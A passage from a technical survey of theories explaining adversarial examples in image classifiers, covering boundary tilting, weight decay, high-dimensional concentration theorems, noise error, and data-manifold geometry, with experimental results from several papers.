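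For linear classifiers, an angle measures the tilt. Let $i$ and $j$ be the mean images of the two classes, and let θ be the angle between the weight vector $w$ and the line that joins the means. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that if the classes are equally large, the average distance from the images to the boundary is

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

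where misclassified images count as negative distances. If the means are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 when θ is zero, 2.5 at 60° and only 0.44 at 85°. The largest average distance belongs to the classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class mean.

A boundary can tilt a lot with almost no loss of accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin (2016) work this out for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. If the low-variance direction is perpendicular to the line joining the class means, the same turn reduces the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

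They propose that overfitting causes the tilt. In the half-image problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no rule could predict those labels on new data. An SVM that tolerated some training errors had a weight vector about 3° from the line joining the means and remained hard to fool. An SVM that had to fit every training image found a direction that happened to separate the noise images, and its weight vector was about 87° from that line. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for GoogLeNet, even though this classifier was linear.

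They then trained SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. As they weakened the regularisation, the angle rose from about 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Up to that level, the weights tilted mostly along directions in which the digits vary a lot, and accuracy improved. Beyond it, the weights tilted increasingly along low-variance directions, which helped to fit the training digits but increased the test error. The weights never tilted along directions in which the training digits did not vary at all, because such a tilt can't help to fit them. The explanation therefore relies on directions in which the data vary weakly, not on directions off the data manifold.

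Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks are vulnerable because of a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but their 2016 paper tests only linear classifiers.

### What weight decay changes

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Researchers have used it to test both explanations, but it is a poor test of linearity because a network with smaller weights isn't necessarily less linear. Galloway and colleagues consider a ReLU network with $l$ layers and no bias terms. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number λ multiplies every class score by $\lambda^l$. This changes the confidence but not the ranking of the classes, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

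This helps explain a result in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020). Li and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, which they used to weaken linearity, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. As the allowed perturbation grew, the networks' accuracy curves repeatedly crossed, while their average-confidence curves stayed clearly apart. They concluded that linearity is related to the high confidence of adversarial errors, but that the accuracy curves don't show that it causes the errors.

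Weight decay can still move the boundary indirectly, because it changes which training images affect the weights. Tanay and Griffin write a linear classifier's loss on an image as a function of $\|w\|_2\, d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary, positive if the image is correctly classified. When $\|w\|_2$ is large, correctly classified images have almost no loss, so training concentrates on the misclassified ones and may tilt the boundary to correct them. When $\|w\|_2$ is small, the loss falls almost linearly with $d(x)$ for every image. Training then maximises the average distance, which turns the weights towards the line joining the class means. By contrast, Galloway and colleagues show that adversarial training with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ replaces $d(x)$ with $d(x) - \epsilon$.

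Goodfellow and colleagues had briefly tried penalising the absolute size of the weights in the first layer of a maxout network. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients brought no regularisation benefit. They had not reported such a test for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, so Galloway and colleagues ran one. They set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with L2 weight decay. Their classifier misclassified 59% of digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25, compared with 99% for the original classifier. It misclassified 4% of clean digits, compared with 1.6% for the original. The two classifiers are equally linear, so linearity can't explain the difference.

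Weight decay also helps small networks somewhat. Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with decay coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger decay reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Fooling this copy also took larger perturbations, which made more sense to a human observer, though the comparison used only one example of each digit. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay usually raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack by 3 to 6 percentage points at perturbation budgets below 16/255. At larger budgets the network without decay did better, but accuracy there was only around 15%.

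The benefit of weight decay seems to shrink in larger networks. In Tanay and Griffin's experience, it helps less the more non-linear the network is. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that stronger decay improved generalisation but made training harder, until training failed completely at a coefficient of 0.01. Adversarially trained networks also had larger weights than ordinary ones, so their robustness did not come from small weights.

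One possible reason is that a penalty on weights limits sensitivity to pixels only when the weights act on pixels directly. Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this by rescaling MNIST so that every principal direction had the same variance, which greatly amplified the directions in which the data had varied least. They trained an SVM on the rescaled data, with regularisation tuned for the best accuracy. Its test error was 1.5%, but a perturbation with a length of around $10^{-18}$ in the original pixels could make it misclassify an image. In a deep network, most weights act on features that earlier layers have transformed.

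### Why the weights line up as they do

The linear argument explains why one gradient is often enough to compute a damaging perturbation, and why that perturbation does far more damage than random noise. It also explains how a classifier as simple as logistic regression can be vulnerable. But it takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training makes $\sum_i |w_i|$ so large compared with the score an attacker has to overcome.

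Boundary tilting is one possible reason, because weights that respond strongly to low-variance directions bring the boundary close to the data. If those directions contain only noise from the training set, better regularisation should make a classifier more robust without making it less accurate. If they contain weak but real information about the class, suppressing that information should reduce accuracy. The weight-decay experiments gave mixed results. The more robust LeNet made fewer errors on clean digits, but the more robust classifier of 3s and 7s made more than twice as many as the less robust one.

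## Theorems about distance in high-dimensional spaces

The linear and tilted-boundary explanations both depend on what a particular classifier has learned. In 2018 several groups proved more general results. They showed that in a space with many dimensions, nearly every input must lie close to an error or to another class, whatever the classifier's boundaries look like. Unlike measurements, these proofs also cover networks that nobody has built yet. But they apply to photographs only if photographs satisfy their assumptions, which turned out to be the weakest part of the argument.

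### Concentration of measure

Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for $d = 3{,}072$, as with the random directions discussed earlier. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around any given equator.

The lower half of the sphere, together with every point within 0.1 of it, covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it covers all but less than one part in seven million. By the isoperimetric inequality, the half-sphere grows least when enlarged in this way, out of all sets that cover half the sphere. Any set of that size, however scattered, therefore lies within 0.1 of nearly every point in 3,072 dimensions. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

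Small sets behave similarly. A cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 in three dimensions but only 0.042 in 3,072 dimensions, where most points are about 0.04 away from the cap. If a classifier gets exactly the inputs in the cap wrong, it is 99% accurate, yet almost every input is close to an error.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on data whose geometry they knew exactly. They drew points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. A classifier can do this perfectly by checking whether a point's distance from the origin is above or below, say, 1.15.

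A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere. Every point on a sphere has the same correct label, so any change in the predicted label is an error. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, so adversarial examples don't need to leave it, at least for this dataset. When the group repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

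A simpler network shows how such errors can coexist with near-perfect accuracy. Its units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range. For a random point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and the individual mistakes cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards an axis with a bad coefficient, where they no longer cancel.

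Training on 50 million points produced a network with every coefficient correct. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network with every coefficient already correct, errors appeared after 1,000 training steps, because training lowers the average loss even if the worst case gets worse.

Their theorem links accuracy to distance. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

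$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The proof uses the fact that errors with a given total area are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap. One coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives the height at which the cap starts. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

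Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 trained networks with this limit. They used three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and trained each four times on each of five amounts of data. At various stages of training, the measured distances were all close to the limit, so almost no arrangement of equally many errors would have been further away. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks because their error rates were too low to estimate from a million samples. On this dataset, a network can become much more robust only if its errors become far rarer.

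### Theorems that cover any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives a class's label to no more than half of the cube, and that the probability density of that class is nowhere higher than some number $U$, where a class spread evenly over the cube has $U = 1$. Then, with probability at least

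$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

a random image from the class either already has the wrong label or gets one after a perturbation of L2 length ε or less. (A misprint in the original doubles the exponent.)

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this probability is 99.3%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but a perturbation of the same length is less visible in an image with more pixels. A perturbation of length 1 is a root-mean-square change of 4.6 grey levels in a CIFAR-10 image and less than one in an ImageNet photograph.

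However, an evenly spread class would consist of pixel noise. Suppose a class of CIFAR-sized images fills a box that covers half the range in each dimension. Its density is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits, and the formula gives a negative probability until ε reaches about 26. A perturbation of that length changes the pixel values by almost half the range from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not rule out robust classifiers for such concentrated classes, and note that the density is infinite if images lie on a manifold of lower dimension. The theorem is weaker still for L-infinity budgets, and they show that this is due to the geometry of the cube, not a loose proof.

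Two other theorems replace the limit on density with different assumptions. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from random Gaussian vectors. These vectors are concentrated, and because the function is smooth, a small change to a vector produces a small change in the image. Together, these properties limit the robustness of every classifier. The paper also proves that some perturbations transfer between classifiers with low error rates. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes that the data distribution itself is concentrated and that the classifier makes some errors, and proves that most inputs are then close to an error.

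The theorems also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to mislabel the perturbed image, so their result doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. Shafahi and colleagues count any change from the original label, so their result covers perfect classifiers too. But a perfect classifier changes its label only where the correct label changes, so for such a classifier the theorem shows that the classes lie close together, not that it makes mistakes.

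A proof that a perturbation exists doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find it in a reasonable time. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly addresses this problem by giving polynomial-time attacks for data whose components vary independently, provided that the classifier's error rate is not negligible.

### Errors in noise and distance to the boundary

One way to avoid assumptions about natural images is to study noise that the experimenter adds. Take an image at distance $r$ from a flat boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. This component is normal with standard deviation σ however many dimensions there are, so the share μ of noisy copies that cross the boundary satisfies

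$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If 1% of the noisy copies of an image cross the decision boundary when σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√d. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. In high dimensions, a small error rate under heavy noise therefore implies an adversarial perturbation much shorter than the noise.

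Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether real networks follow this relation. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary, whether the network had trained on clean or noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts.

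The agreement is looser for single images. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the boundary with that label is 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label succeeded at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack succeeded at only 0.024.

The relation for clean images is an observation that depends on nearly flat boundaries. For noisy images, the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise proves that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit too.

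Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given how often networks err in noise. This leaves open why networks err in noise so much more than people do. Training on noise doesn't remove these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Robustness to small perturbations and robustness to noise usually rise together, but an adversarially trained MNIST network improved only on small perturbations.

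### Why random tests miss the weakness

If errors in noise imply adversarial examples, random testing should expose a vulnerable network. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, show why it usually doesn't. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image, and that a tester draws random perturbations evenly from a ball of radius $R$ around it. The chance that one of them changes the label is at most

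$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one causes an error less than once in ten million attempts. At five times the length, the probability is below $10^{-27}$. This is consistent with the results of Ford and colleagues, since noise must be about 24 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to produce a 1% error rate.

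Sutton and colleagues also describe a simple model in which a classifier is both accurate and vulnerable. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are $2r$ apart, and the decision boundary is the plane midway between the centres. When $r$ is small, such balls would overlap almost completely in two or three dimensions. In many dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly every point is on the correct side and about $r$ from the boundary. With evenly filled balls and $r = 0.05$, the error rate is at most about 1% in 3,072 dimensions and two in a million in 10,000 dimensions. The same step towards the boundary, slightly longer than $r$, is adversarial for almost every point in a class, so the model also has universal perturbations.

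They tested real networks by trying 2,000 random perturbations on each image for which an attack had already succeeded. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each of several pairs of classes, and the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one caused a misclassification for 0.2% of these vulnerable images. This rose to 2.6% for perturbations up to five times as long and 41% for those up to ten times as long. For two ImageNet networks, perturbations up to ten times as long caused misclassifications for only 2.5% and 1.4% of vulnerable images.

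The CIFAR-10 figures are much higher than a flat boundary would produce. At ten times the length, 2,000 attempts should expose at most about one image in 5,000. One likely reason is that the attack followed a single gradient direction and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half the estimate, 2,000 attempts would usually be enough. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

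The two groups disagree somewhat about whether noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images made networks moderately more robust to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found that noise did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and greatly lowered accuracy.

### Whether natural images are concentrated

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a counterexample to their theorem in MNIST. A sphere extends equally in all directions, but handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. The group drew a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A small error rate therefore doesn't require errors to be that close in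 MNIST, so their closeness must have another cause. The group also placed a boundary across a direction of low variation. Only 0.01% of the digits lay beyond it, but the average distance to that region was just 0.084, a situation Tanay and Griffin describe as a tilted boundary.

Other researchers have since estimated how concentrated MNIST and CIFAR-10 are. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that these estimates used only small images and can't show what happens as resolution rises. The team therefore built three datasets, each containing the same pictures at several resolutions: 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators, to be classified by generator (ResynthDB).

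To see how much of the cube a class occupies, they fitted a box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and wrote the volume of the box as $e^{-\lambda d}$. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 of the pixel range to 0.05. For Food-30, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for ResynthDB from 1.28 to 2.70.

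With a class this compact, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about realistic attacks. Even at λ = 0.80, it requires a root-mean-square change of about half the range from black to white, while the attacks in the 2026 study typically changed pixel values by between a thousandth and a hundredth of the range. The estimates are rough because each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies to reach at least 30,000, but such copies can't represent all the pictures a class might contain, and the true volumes may be larger. Still, the gap between the change the theorem requires and the changes the attacks made is too wide for moderate errors in λ to close.

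Even when classes are compact, a robust classifier exists only if they lie far enough apart, which is hard to check for real images.

Human vision gives another reason to doubt that the theorems apply. They cover every way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do. If geometry alone put almost every photograph within an invisible change of another class, invisible changes would alter what people see in almost every photograph. Unless people are far more susceptible to such changes than they appear to be, the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues must fail for photographs at these distances. Under the version by Mahloujifar and colleagues, people could be less susceptible than networks because they make fewer errors, but on a sphere this would help very little, since doubling the distance to an error requires cutting a 1% error rate to about one in 600,000. The objection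 is weaker against the noise relation of Ford and colleagues, because people are better than networks at recognising noisy images.

### Vulnerability as resolution rises

Even if the theorems don't apply, the number of dimensions might still matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four architectures at four image resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Some had no defence, and others used adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. For each network, they measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

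The reported mean squared change per pixel value fell by a factor of 6 to 22 for the most robust network at each resolution. The table converts these figures into grey levels and L2 lengths.

| Dataset | Root-mean-square change, 64 × 64 | Root-mean-square change, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 grey levels | 1.7 grey levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
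| Food-30 | 4.5 grey levels | 1.9 grey levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 grey levels | 0.5 grey levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The change per pixel became smaller, but the perturbation's L2 length increased. If resolution made no difference to robustness, the change per pixel would stay the same and the L2 length would grow by a factor of 6.25. If the networks behaved as the cube theorem predicts for evenly spread classes, the L2 length would stay the same. The results lie between these two cases, so the networks became easier to fool with changes that are hard to see.

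The study also covers targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label covers at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, targeting a particular label adds at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ to the L2 length that the concentration argument requires. For $V_0$ = 0.001 this bound is about 1.5 at any resolution, so the addition matters less as the allowed length grows. The proof again needs a limit on the density of each class, so it has the same difficulty with real images.

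In their experiments, targeted perturbations were nearly twice as long as untargeted ones at 64 by 64 pixels, averaged over the possible target labels. At 400 by 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 1.5 for VegSeed and 1.6 for Food-30 but rose slightly to 2.0 for ResynthDB. The group suspects numerical error in the ResynthDB result, where the perturbations are extremely small. Even for the hardest target label, the perturbations were only about two and a half times as long as untargeted ones.

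Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, which suggests that architecture alone can produce adversarial examples before training.

Shafahi and colleagues separated some of these causes by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured as an L2 length, then grows in proportion to the width of the image. The robustness of adversarially trained networks grew at the same rate, as that of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had on enlarged digits. Ordinarily trained networks, however, became much easier to fool as the digits grew. The information in the digits was the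 same at every size, so the networks and their training must have caused the difference.

How easily a network is fooled also depends on the data. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks far easier to fool than networks trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which spreads each class over more of the input space.

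## What training leaves undetermined away from the data

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but the images differ mostly along a small number of directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and that 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, which has 784 values per image, the numbers are 86 and 153. A curved data manifold could fit the images with even fewer dimensions.

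Training lowers the loss on images that lie on or near this manifold. According to the off-manifold account, training therefore determines how the class scores change along the manifold but not in the many directions that lead off it, and attacks use those directions. The simplest case is a linear score $w^\top x$ with images that lie exactly in a subspace. Adding to $w$ a vector perpendicular to that subspace changes none of the training scores, but the longer the added vector, the closer the boundary comes to every image. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers never had such a perpendicular component, but a network that starts from random weights does, and ordinary training may not remove it.

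### Training on balls around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) traces the problem to codimension, which is $d-k$ for a data manifold of $k$ dimensions in an input space of $d$ dimensions. The attacker may move any point on the manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all $d$ dimensions, so a classifier can label every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong in much of the tube. In the spheres studied by Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, the codimension is only 1 and the errors lay on the manifold itself.

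Adversarial training teaches a network the right label within a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how much of the tube these balls fill. For $n$ training images and a manifold $M$ with $k$-dimensional volume $\mathrm{vol}_k(M)$, the share is at most

$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)},$$

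where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself.

For a two-dimensional surface of area $A$, the limit simplifies to $2\pi\epsilon^2 n/(dA)$. Even if there are enough training images that discs of radius $\epsilon$ around them have a total area ten times that of the surface, the balls fill at most 0.65% of the tube in 3,072 dimensions. For a 20-dimensional manifold with the same tenfold coverage, they fill less than $10^{-24}$ of it. The fractions are this small because nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only almost directly above its centre.

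A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, needs far fewer examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the two methods on two flat, parallel sheets of $k$ dimensions, one for each class. To guarantee correct labels throughout the tube, training on balls takes at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or about a thousand times as many for $k = 20$. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer because the region closest to a given training image extends out from the sheet well beyond the ball.

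These results concern what training on the balls guarantees. A network trained on the balls also labels the space between them, and may do so correctly. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues withstood attacks on nearly half of the test images, none of which was the centre of a training ball.

A network that classified every point in the tube correctly would still be robust only under the norm that defines the tube. For two concentric spheres, the best boundary under the L2 norm is a third sphere midway between them, but the best boundary under the L-infinity norm comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. In 500 dimensions, with the radii Gilmer and colleagues used (1 and 1.3), the L-infinity boundary comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, compared with 0.15 for the midway sphere.

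### The dimpled manifold model

Codimension allows errors off the manifold but doesn't determine where a trained network's boundary lies. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a specific shape for this boundary. The data manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of images from two classes scattered over it. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, rather than forming a vertical wall that winds between the clusters. A tiny vertical step then changes the label the network gives an image, although the nearest real image of the other class may be far away along the sheet.

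The dimpled manifold model divides training into two phases. The decision boundary of an untrained network cuts through the cube of possible images at random. In the first phase, each update moves the boundary towards the images on its wrong side, until it lies close to the image manifold. In the second, training only has to make shallow dimples in the boundary around the examples, so that it passes each one on the correct side. Shamir and colleagues argue that this is easier than making the boundary cross the manifold between clusters, because it can pass under one cluster and still pass over its neighbour. If the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, the dimples can be very shallow, which makes the network easier to train and also easier to attack. The boundary is close to all the data, as in boundary tilting, but it bends to follow a curved manifold.

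This would explain why perturbations look like noise. If a perturbation is perpendicular to the directions in which pictures of cats differ from pictures of guacamole, we shouldn't expect it to look like guacamole. A random vector in the perpendicular space changes all the pixel values slightly, which looks like faint static. The model can also be used to reinterpret experiments that seem to show that perturbations carry real class information. It doesn't explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call the main remaining mystery.

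They tested whether attacks are perpendicular to the manifold by dividing the length of a perturbation by the length of its projection onto the manifold. For a random vector, this ratio is about $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input space and $k$ is the dimension of the manifold. They first used artificial data, made by mapping points from a 128-dimensional cube into 3,072 dimensions, where a random vector has a ratio of 4.9. The ratio for the first step of an attack was about 33 with a trigonometric mapping and 18 with a polynomial one, so these attacks were much closer to perpendicular than a random vector would be. With a linear mapping, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely within the data subspace.

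For natural images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They also ran attacks restricted to the manifold, and compared how far these had to move an image with how far an unrestricted attack had to move it.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for an attack | Distance along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
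|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks were at angles of 74 to 80 degrees to the manifold, and restricting them to off-manifold directions lengthened them by only 1 to 3%. A random vector would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and for MNIST and ImageNet it would be closer to perpendicular than the attacks were, so these results support the model less strongly than Shamir and colleagues claim. The last column is weak evidence for a similar reason. By the $r\sqrt{d/m}$ relation of Fawzi and colleagues, an attack within a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold would need 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the unrestricted distance, and only for CIFAR-10 were attacks along the manifold harder than that. The attacks therefore leave the manifold largely because most directions lead off it, and these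 figures give little sign that the networks are especially sensitive in those directions.

Shamir and colleagues also report that the part of a perturbation lying along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the total effect on the scores. These figures add little, because for a nearly linear score the share should be about one divided by the square of the attack's ratio, or 7%, 3% and 3%.

The pictures of the attacks fit the model better. An attack along the manifold added a loop to a 7, turning it into a 9. Another attack turned a plane into a ship, and its on-manifold part coloured the grass blue, while the off-manifold parts looked like noise. Part of this contrast comes from the method, since an autoencoder trained on images represents the ways images typically differ.

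To look for the two phases, the group trained a network to distinguish two arbitrary sets of CIFAR-10 classes and measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary after each pass through the data. The distance fell at first and then stayed roughly constant. The fall is consistent with the clinging phase, but the constant distance afterward is not evidence for dimples, because the average would also stay constant if none formed.

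### Adversarial examples on the manifold

If attacks worked only by leaving the data manifold, no adversarial examples would lie on it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for on-manifold examples using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Six numbers describe the transformation of a given letter in a given font, so its manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional input space.

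They began with ordinary projected gradient descent. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that the six transformations could produce, and it was almost always the original. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as the off-manifold account predicts. But a random perturbation would also have been nearly perpendicular to the manifold, with only about 9% of its length along the six directions. They found similar results for handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, using a rougher approximation of the manifold.

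The second attack changed the six numbers instead of the pixels. It searched within a limit for the transformation that most increased the network's loss, keeping the letter and font fixed. For EMNIST, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative network for each class and attacked the numbers from which that network produces an image. They found on-manifold adversarial examples for every dataset, although these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the face examples did not look realistic, because the generative networks for faces were too poor.

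When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed unless the network had trained on adversarial examples. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, inputs that could occur naturally and that the network gets wrong. Training on these examples also improved test accuracy on the transformed letters, especially when there were few training images.

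Adversarial examples therefore don't have to leave the manifold, as the concentric spheres example had already suggested. Standard attacks mostly do leave it, though, and training on additional natural images doesn't correct the errors they find there. We would expect this if natural images don't determine the classifier's scores off the manifold, but it doesn't explain why those scores are so sensitive.

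### Random weights before and after training

The random weights with which training begins may be one source of the sensitivity. The decision boundary of a linear classifier with random weights lies about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ from a $d$-dimensional input $x$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is less than 2% of the image's norm. Several groups have proved that random fully connected networks also have adversarial perturbations of roughly this size.

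*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends this to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. "Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights. For an input chosen in advance and weights drawn from the usual Gaussian starting distribution, a single gradient step of about the size above has at least a 95% chance of changing the label. The proof shows that the random network's score is small, that its gradient is not, and that the gradient changes little over the step.

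The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, and training could in principle move the boundary away from the data. An untrained network assigns labels arbitrarily, so the fact that a small change can alter them is hardly surprising. The theorem also assumes two classes, a fixed number of layers, a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and filters that wrap around the edges of the image. The activation function must be smooth, which rules out ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. The step length contains unspecified constants that depend on the depth and the activation function.

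Melamed and colleagues identify a case in which part of the random start survives. Their network has a single hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

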